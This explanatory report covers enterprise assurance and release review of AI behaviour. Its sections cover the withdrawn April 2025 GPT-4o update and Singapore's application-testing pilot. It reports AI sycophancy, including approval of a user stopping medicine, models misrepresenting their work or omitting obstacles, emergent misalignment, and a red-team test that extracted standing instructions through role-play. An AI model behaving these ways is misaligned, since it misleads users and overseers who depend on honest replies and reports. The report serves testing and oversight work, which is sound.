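# Enterprise assurance and release review of AI model behaviour

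## What assurance and release review mean for AI behaviour

AI assurance means gathering and checking evidence so that someone can justifiably rely on a claim about an AI system. Release review is how an organisation decides whether a model, an update or an application may go to users. Most methods for both come from quality assurance and risk management, which developed around products whose behaviour an engineer could specify in advance.

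Suppose a retailer's website has an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up orders and pays refunds, and the team must decide whether to release a new version. The model is the trained system inside the assistant, in this case a large language model. The application is the whole product, which includes the model, the retailer's written instructions, its documents on returns, the tools that open an order or send money back, and the customers who use it. A new version can change any of these. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, lists five kinds of change that call for review: an edited prompt or configuration, retraining, a new version of the organisation's own model, a supplier's change of model, and an update to the documents the system reads from. If the retailer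 rewrites one paragraph of its refund policy, it has therefore changed the application, even though the model is the same.

### The release sequence

The process normally starts with a statement of intended use. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to document the system's purpose, its users and their expectations, and the setting in which it will run. The retailer might write that the assistant handles order queries and refunds up to £100, and gives no advice on credit.

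Next the team lists what could go wrong, which is hard. *Findings and recommendations*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, reports on a pilot in which staff from 21 government agencies tried a draft AI impact assessment in late 2024. Forty-three percent of survey responses named the risk assessment as a particularly challenging section, and participants remarked that assessing officers "don't know what they don't know". Still, close to two-thirds of respondents said the impact assessment had helped them find risks that their existing processes would have missed. Most of them tried it only on simple, low-risk uses, so the pilot provides little evidence about harder ones.

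The team then sets acceptance criteria, the results a version must reach before it can go out. It should fix them before testing, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, because a team that has already seen a score of 88% will find reasons why 88% is enough. CDDO publishes default floors for public services, graded by how much harm a mistake could do:

| Measure | Low risk | Medium | High | Critical |
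|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs on a reference test set | at least 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | at most 15 points | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsupported claims | at most 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct refusal of unsafe or out-of-scope requests | at least 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

CDDO puts "non-critical user advice" in the medium tier and advice "with real consequence" in the high one. A public body's refund assistant could plausibly go in either, but the permitted rate of unsupported claims is 5% in the medium tier and 2% in the high tier.

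*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a company that used an automatic release gate for a marketing assistant. Each build had to complete at least 80% of test tasks, keep track of earlier conversation in 90% of research tests, answer within 15 seconds in 95% of cases, pass 95% of safety tests and cite evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it. A build that met every threshold went forward. The gate rejected any build that fell below 70% of any threshold and held anything in between for engineers to review. Over 38 runs it rejected two builds, both for failing to cite evidence, and both would have passed without that criterion.

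The thresholds are looser than they look. The assistant completed 92–95% of its tasks before the study, yet a build that dropped to 81% would still go forward. A fixed threshold misses this kind of regression, where a previously acceptable behaviour gets worse in a new version, unless the team also compares each build with the last. The safety threshold for automatic rejection is 70% of 95%, or 66.5%, so a build that failed a third of its safety tests would be held rather than automatically rejected.

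Next, the team tests the system against the criteria, people who did not build it review it, and a named person who answers for the decision approves it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that a team should decide before launch which of the assistant's actions a person must approve first, which a person can check later, and which need no check. The release then happens in stages. For its high-risk tier, CDDO prescribes a "canary" release, which sends 5% of traffic to a new model version, then 25%, then all of it, with a switch to turn it off at any point. Afterwards, the team monitors live behaviour and keeps the old version ready for rollback. Rollback matters because the earlier steps can miss problems, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew after it had passed review.

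### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test feeds a program a fixed input and compares the output with the one correct answer. A program that passes today will pass tomorrow unless someone changes it.

A language model can give different outputs to the same input, even when developers set its "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to hardware arithmetic, differences in how systems implement word choice, and the way servers batch requests. The effect on business tasks is large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and had 18 models attempt each one 20 times with a simulated customer. They graded the final state of the company's records, so a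 polite reply that left the order unchanged counted as a failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt score, 66.5%, but succeeded on all 20 attempts in only 47.5% of the tasks.

The failures were concentrated in roughly half the tasks, where the model succeeded about 36% of the time on average. It succeeded in all 20 runs on the other half. If every task had carried the same independent 66.5% chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰). A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and every time on 10.9%, so a single test run could have gone either way on nearly four tasks in five. The simulated customers were also cooperative and never changed their minds.

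In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. Their score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, they report consistency separately from accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of rising capability.

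Free text also has many acceptable answers. Testers call whatever they use to judge whether an output is right an "oracle", and a question about returning opened headphones has no single correct string to serve as one. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains one way round this, metamorphic testing, in which the tester compares several outputs with each other. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, one customer asks to "cancel my subscription" and another asks to "end my plan". The assistant should do the same thing for both, and a tester can check that it does without knowing what the right thing is. The check won't catch an error that both answers share.

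Another option is to have a second model grade the answers. Maiorano tried this on 60 cases and found very little agreement between the grading model and the gate (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). He attributes the disagreement to the two checks covering different failures. The gate caught slow responses and misrouted requests, which do not show in the text, while the grader caught poor content that passed the gate's structural checks.

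Customers can type anything, and the reply depends on the conversation so far and on outside information as well as on the last message, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out. Software engineers can measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, for instance by the share of its lines that ran. Huo and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI agents, so passing every test doesn't show how much the tests left out. Maiorano's test set grew from 59 scenarios to 133. According to *From Untestable to Testable*, real confidence often requires millions of inputs because failures can be sparse and subtle.

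Finally, an engineer who edits the invoicing code can usually work out which other parts of the program depend on it and retest those, but someone who trains a model further has no equivalent way to work out which other behaviours will change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a finding that further training on insecure computer code led a safety-trained model to give misaligned answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". This effect, called emergent misalignment, can occur even when the new data make up a small fraction of everything the model learned from, according to *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026). The cause is not settled, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations: the training strengthens a latent "persona", the model picks up the intent that the data imply, or something in the training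 process itself is responsible. The original experiments used deliberately bad data, so they don't show how likely a retailer's routine update is to cause the same problem, but they do show that it is unsafe to retest only the topic that the new data covered.

### Who does the testing

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for terms used in product certification, classifies assessments by who carries them out. The provider of the product carries out a first-party assessment. Purchasers, users and others with a user's interest in the product carry out second-party assessments. Someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product carries out a third-party assessment.

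An internal review team that had no hand in building the assistant is still a first party under these definitions, and so is an outside consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control. Such a team can still be useful. NIST asks for regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers, on the grounds that independent review makes testing more effective and reduces internal bias and conflicts of interest. The developers wrote the tests with certain failures in mind, and they usually want to ship. A colleague from another department will think of different failures but still answers to the same chief executive. An outside firm can be independent of the chief executive too, unless it depends on the vendor for its next contract.

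ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. This definition does not require anyone to act on what the reviewer finds. Bank rules on model risk in the United States and Singapore address that gap through "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

Distance from the developer can also limit an assessor's access to information. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) records complaints from assurance firms that they cannot get enough information about the systems they assess, because their clients worry that sharing too much would compromise commercial confidentiality or security. The developer has the strongest reason to be lenient, but it usually also has the most access to the system.

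### Residual risk and risk appetite

Testing cannot bring the chance of harm to zero, so the retailer has to accept some risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and wrongly refuses a refund in 1% of them. If human reviewers catch 800 of those 1,000 errors, the residual risk is 200 wrongful refusals a month, plus any kinds of error the estimate leaves out.

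Whether 200 is acceptable depends on an organisation's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. NIST uses the related term "risk tolerance", the readiness to bear a risk to achieve an objective, and does not prescribe a level. CDDO says that, on its scale from "averse" to "eager", public bodies should be averse to security risk, accept minimal risk on fairness, and be open to financial risk.

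The estimate of the remaining risk is itself uncertain. In the Australian pilot, officials had to rate each risk after taking mitigations into account. The Digital Transformation Agency concluded that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely, because officials had to judge the danger and the quality of the mitigations at the same time. It now plans to have them rate the risk before mitigations.

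### Two framings

In the enterprise framing, AI behaviour is a matter of product quality and organisational risk. The concerns are errors, legal liability, compliance and reputation, mostly as they affect customers, staff and the organisation itself. For the retailer, that means wrong refunds, leaked addresses, discriminatory treatment and an embarrassing screenshot in a newspaper. NIST encourages this approach by advising organisations to manage AI risks alongside cybersecurity and privacy risks, within their existing risk processes.

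The catastrophic-risk framing treats AI behaviour as a possible cause of very large, perhaps irreversible harm to people outside the organisation. Reviewers ask what a model could do in the hands of an attacker or when acting outside its instructions, and whether anyone could stop or undo the damage. Some developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards or to withholding the model. OpenAI's 2026 release decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra fall under this kind of review. Under NIST's framework, where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease safely until those risks can be sufficiently managed.

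### The buyer's position

The retailer might have trained its own model, but most organisations buy AI rather than build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by the trade body techUK. For that reason, techUK calls procurement one of the most consequential points of control.

A buyer does not see how a model was trained and sees few of its tests. NIST warns that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and that its measures may not match those of the organisation that deploys the system. A vendor's 95% score on its own test questions may have little to do with how the model performs for this retailer's customers. Developers, in turn, often do not know how their customers will use the system. The buyer knows its own refund policy and complaints, so it can write tests that the vendor could not. In ISO/IEC's terms, the retailer is a second party when it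 tests the vendor's model. It is a first party for the assistant that it builds on that model and offers to the public, and it cannot hand responsibility for the assistant back to the vendor.

The vendor can also change the model after the sale. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that providers update their models frequently and sometimes without explicit versioning, so evidence that a buyer gathered in March may not apply to the model it is using in June. CDDO's answer is a "presumption to pause": when a supplier changes the model, the service stops until the organisation has revalidated it. However, CDDO's own table varies the response by risk. For low-risk services, the only listed response is to notify the owner, while critical services must halt until the senior owner signs off. These measures depend on the buyer finding out about the change. If the vendor gives no notice,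 the buyer's main protection is to keep its own tests and run them on a schedule, whether or not anything appears to have changed.

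## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which passed review and was withdrawn

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. It restored the old version within days because the new one was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance through flattery or excessive agreement. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

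Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from OpenAI's own account of its mistake, the post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said only that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the earlier statement "relatively thin" and likened the later one to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service fails.

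### The review in force in April 2025

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single candidate model and put it through review.

The review included offline evaluations, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts with no real users involved. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.

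Internal experts also spent a good deal of time talking to each candidate, in spot checks that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and they judged whether the replies felt helpful and respectful. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes judgement and taste. The checks are meant to catch problems that automated tests and user trials miss.

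The safety evaluations were the part that OpenAI describes as blocking, so a candidate that failed them could not launch. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a crime, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. It used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

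OpenAI ran two further checks on some models. For potentially frontier models, it assessed whether a release could enable severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For those models, and for risky new products, it also ran red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses. Neither check was designed to find flattery, and OpenAI didn't say in its post-mortem whether it ran either one on the April update.

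Finally, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

This arrangement could stop the release of a model that helped someone carry out an attack, but it had no blocking test for sycophancy, such as telling a user that a bad plan was brilliant.

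### How the flattery got in

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model.

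The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

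A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and user ratings. A user says they have quit their job to sell candles and have no savings. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. Three separate changes each move 0.1 of the weight from the main signal to user ratings.

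| Changes made | Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

When an engineer tests any one change alone, the candid reply still scores well above the flattering one. Only the combined changes make the flattering reply score higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. To catch this, the team has to test the combined model specifically for flattery. OpenAI tested the combined model but did not test specifically for flattery.

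### Why the tests missed it

The offline evaluations, including those on behaviour, "generally looked good" because none of them specifically measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as a model mirroring its user or encouraging emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

The safety evaluations mainly tested how the model responds to users who try to misuse it. In a sycophantic conversation, the user isn't trying to misuse the model and is the person at risk. The tests on suicide and health might have caught some of the worst replies, but OpenAI does not explain why they did not flag a problem.

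The A/B test has a more basic problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and then judged it partly by the same kind of data. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then scores well in the test. More participants would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Later research suggests that people do prefer flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports on a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering replies and came away more convinced that they were right. The study also tested 11 models on personal dilemmas and found that they sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did.

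The hands-on spot checks came closest to catching the problem, because some testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly made it part of these checks, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

### The decision to launch

The update had good test scores and a good user trial, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, citing the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

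Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks. ISPR's *Perils of presence* asks why a company would have expert testers if it gives their expertise no more weight than the crowd's opinion.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. "Slightly off" is too vague for an engineer to fix, and a company that stopped every release because a tester was uneasy might never release anything. OpenAI did not say in its post-mortem how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, which would help in judging the decision.

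However, the two kinds of evidence were compatible. The trial showed that people liked the replies, and the testers said that the model behaved oddly. One would expect both from a model that flatters its users, so the good ratings gave little reason to dismiss the testers. OpenAI could have asked the testers to collect the replies that bothered them and turned those into a test. This would probably have meant a short delay to an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle.

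The testers had the expertise for effective challenge, and their warning reached the decision-makers, but they did not have the standing to stop the launch.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It spent the following two days monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

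One can argue that the quick withdrawal shows the system working. OpenAI makes part of this argument itself, writing that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. No test set covers everything people will say to a chatbot, so a sensible release process includes a way to reverse the faults that get through. OpenAI had a first fix in place less than four days after the rollout began and had restored the old model after about five.

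The monitoring and rollback worked, but only after OpenAI had given the update to everyone. It went from a small trial to full release in two days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The canary schedule that CDDO prescribes for high-risk public services would have sent 5% of traffic to the update first. If usage was evenly spread, that is roughly 25 million people, surely enough for screenshots of absurd praise to start circulating. OpenAI would probably have discovered the problem with about a twentieth of the exposure.

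A rollback also changes only future replies. Restoring the old model on the Tuesday did not help anyone who had stopped taking a medicine on the Saturday because of an approving reply from ChatGPT. This fault was easy to see, but a milder one might have stayed in place for months because the people it affected would have liked it.

### What OpenAI promised to change

As its main reform, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that can block a launch, and would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each one. It also committed to blocking a release on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

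OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, broaden its offline evaluations, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to interactive testing. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update, and its release notes had included too little about the changes, so companies whose staff relied on ChatGPT had little warning that its behaviour would change.

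In making this commitment, OpenAI did not say how strong a qualitative signal must be, who may invoke it, or what happens when the testers and the product team disagree. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping its promise, because a release that reviewers stop in private usually leaves no public trace. They can check which measurements OpenAI publishes and what it releases despite a bad result.

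### Sycophancy measurements since 2025

OpenAI published the clearest figures three months later, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a released model's tests, known limitations and safeguards. OpenAI tested the models on conversations resembling real traffic and scored their replies for sycophancy (lower is better). The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, the fast model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

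This is a large improvement, and the agreement between the fixed test and live traffic makes it more believable. OpenAI had also changed its A/B test since April to count sycophantic replies in a random sample instead of relying on user approval. But the scores are hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not explain what 0.052 means for a user. The card also gives no score for the withdrawn April version, so readers cannot tell how much that version differed from the ones before and after it.

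OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a real short-term gain but warns that such training may teach a model to flatter in ways that people do not notice. If the training and testing scores both miss this subtler flattery, both will improve while it remains. The card does not say how different the two scores are.

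Outside research supports the direction of the change. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also cites the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

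The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026 that linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, several of them involving GPT-4o. These links do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, and other models were involved in some cases. At least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o followed, and OpenAI has since retired the model. The April rollback therefore removed one bad version of GPT-4o but did not settle whether the restored version was safe for vulnerable users.

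OpenAI's later publications put more emphasis on those users. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut undesired responses by 65–80%. By 2026 the company was testing the model in multi-turn conversations with simulated users, with separate scores for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. These tests can find problems that build up during a long conversation, which scoring a single reply would miss. They do not measure ordinary flattery about a business plan or a poem.

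OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a decision like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model, saying that it would keep monitoring and investigate the disagreement between the results. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave good results with real users more weight than a warning from another part of the review. This time it was counting harmful replies rather than user approval, and it published the regression on the day of release. But conversations about self-harm make up a small share of traffic, so an online experiment can easily miss a change in them.

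The main safety, health and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) have no separate sycophancy score. They do report that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance and on two tests of honesty with users. On coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning effort. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often. OpenAI had also introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it, so some behavioural tests could now stop a model well before launch. They were a response to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act on its own, not to flattery.

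An update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, came out on 29 October 2026 with the stated aim of shorter answers and less flattering language. According to Infobae, OpenAI's note on the update gave no comparison of how much the old and new versions flatter. The company did publish what happened to other qualities. Factual error rates rose on all six of its measures, though they stayed below those of the August model, and the health scores fell:

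| Test (out of 100, higher is better) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version's MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was about as uncertain, the 3.05-point fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would seldom produce a fall that large. Answers also became about 12% shorter, but OpenAI adjusts its main HealthBench score for length, so shorter answers alone should not explain that drop.

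OpenAI kept its promise here to disclose the known limitations of a small update. Readers can see what the update made worse but not whether it achieved its purpose. The disclosure also shows why a single sycophancy test would not be enough to approve a release. An update can make a model both less flattering and less accurate, and someone still has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

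That judgement may become harder to turn into a test. Tom's Guide reports that in its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style instructions and told the model to adapt its tone to each person's preferences. Some people prefer to hear that they are right, so testers will need a way to distinguish a tone that suits the user from agreement that misleads them.

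In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The safety highlights discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* include no sycophancy figure, but they do include a related fault. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which may give users an overly favourable picture of it.

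## Singapore's programme for testing deployed AI applications

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each organisation's application had a fairly narrow job, unlike the general-purpose model that OpenAI had to review. These jobs included summarising medical reports, helping to investigate money laundering and answering questions from a bank's staff.

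According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 12 of the applications served staff and five served customers or the public. In 12 cases, the output went to a person before it led to any action. Every application had to be live or intended to go live, which ruled out demonstrations. The testers had to run technical tests rather than review compliance paperwork, and test the application rather than only the model inside it. They could not belong to the organisation that had built or deployed the application.

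The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons for concentrating on applications. The first is that tolerance for errors depends on context. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can. The second is that applications are complex. They connect the model to existing data, processes and systems, and each connection can fail. A well-behaved model will still misinform a customer if the search tool retrieves last year's refund policy. The Foundation calls work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient" and wants a shift towards the reliability of applications. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could agree that work on model safety is not sufficient and still oppose that shift.

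This choice made the testing take more work. Participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content, and none had the right test data readily available.

### Summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under US guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it at scale without a person checking every summary. It therefore needed to trust both the application and the off-the-shelf metric, from an open-source toolkit, that it used to score the summaries.

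The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had supplied reference answers. SoftServe used one script to compare the extracted facts with the experts' facts and another to compare the recommendations, instead of scoring each summary as a piece of prose. It also wrote the guidelines as rules in code, so that a program could work out which recommendation followed from a given set of facts. Another check looked for contradictions, such as a report that recorded no adenomas (a type of polyp) but gave a size for the largest one. None of the grading used a language model. The work took the two teams roughly 30 hours.

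The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but they published some lessons. The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, probably because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. A test that checked only the final answer would pass these cases, even though the same mistake could change the advice for another patient.

The test itself had faults. SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases, and the team did not check the experts' answers for contradictions as planned. The case study also suggests that extracting one fact at a time is significantly more accurate than extracting all eight together. But by its own description, the facts extracted one at a time were used as the reference answers, so that method could hardly have scored lower.

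For the test, the hospital changed its prompt so that the application listed the facts in a fixed format. The case study recommends further changes, such as quoting the passage behind each fact and sending low-confidence cases to a person, but it does not record whether the hospital adopted them. It also does not report how well the original metric performed, which was one of the hospital's main questions.

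### An airline's search assistant

Singapore Airlines' public website has an assistant that answers travel questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The testing firm Resaro examined it in an earlier IMDA project, separate from the pilot. According to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the team considered five kinds of risk and, after allowing for the airline's existing safeguards, chose to focus on inaccurate or incomplete answers. Its stated concern was that such answers could cause the organisation financial loss or reputational damage.

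The test set contained 2,800 questions. A language model helped generate about two-thirds of them from scratch, and the rest were variations on the airline's own test questions, with misspellings and synonyms like those real customers use.

To grade an answer, Resaro used a language model to break both the answer and the reference answer into separate claims. A judge model then checked the two lists against each other. Suppose the reference answer says that a traveller needs a visa, a return ticket, a blank passport page and six months' validity on the passport. The assistant mentions the visa and the six months, and adds that the visa is free, which appears nowhere in the reference. Two of its three claims have support, so its precision is 2/3. It has covered two of the four necessary claims, so its recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines the two:

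F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

The score shows that the answer is poor but not why, so Resaro also measured whether the search tool had found the necessary documents, whether it had returned irrelevant ones, and whether the answer's claims appeared in the retrieved documents. If no retrieved document mentions a free visa, the language model invented the claim. If an irrelevant document mentions one, the engineers should start with the search tool.

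Resaro's method gives every claim the same weight, so omitting the visa lowers the score by the same amount as omitting the blank page. Resaro lists weighting claims differently and running each question several times as improvements to make. It published no scores for the airline's assistant and no figure for how often its judge model agreed with human graders. The airline had made improvements after its internal tests, but Resaro does not say what the airline changed after the outside test.

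### A manufacturer's chatbot in two languages

The most specific published finding came from a test of a chatbot that staff at an unnamed high-tech manufacturer used to look up proprietary product information. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) summarises the case. The testing firm Vulcan tried to extract confidential specifications and the chatbot's standing instructions, in English and Chinese. A language model graded the replies, and people reviewed those containing specialised terms.

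Vulcan found that safeguards that passed tests in English could fail in Chinese, and that role-play was the most effective form of attack. Retrieval made the chatbot's answers more relevant but gave it more confidential material to leak. Vulcan recommended masking sensitive details before they enter the search index, checking who may open each document, and testing every supported language. IMDA's summary does not include failure rates or list which recommendations the manufacturer followed.

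IMDA gives more detail about GPT-Legal, a tool it developed with the Singapore Academy of Law to summarise court judgments. After automated and human tests, the developers made the tool highlight paragraphs that the judgment only weakly supports and names that do not appear in it. The highlighting helps lawyers find errors but does not correct them.

### IMDA's Starter Kit

IMDA drew on the pilot and a public consultation to write the Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing before release. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that the draft covered four risks. The final version of January 2026 added a fifth, bias in decision-making.

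An organisation starts by listing the common uses of its application and deciding which of the five risks matter for each. IMDA gives the example of an internal medical chatbot, for which it ranks inaccuracy and bias above data leakage because outsiders cannot access the chatbot. Leakage can still be a critical concern for an internal application, as it was for the manufacturer's chatbot. IMDA recommends a small leakage test even where the risk looks low.

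The second step is testing. IMDA recommends testing the whole application first:

| Risk | What the tester tries | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions with known answers, and off-topic questions that the application should decline | Precision and recall of claims |
| Bias in decision-making | Cases from different groups, and pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant detail | Gap in error rates; share of decisions that flip |
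| Undesirable content | Malicious, ambiguous and harmless requests | Share of replies that break the rules |
| Data leakage | Requests for specific records that the application can reach | Share of attempts that leak data; number of messages before a leak |
| Adversarial prompts | Attack techniques combined with harmful goals, in messages or hidden in documents | Share of attacks that succeed |

For undesirable content and leakage, the tester also sends legitimate requests. An application that refuses everything leaks nothing, but it is useless.

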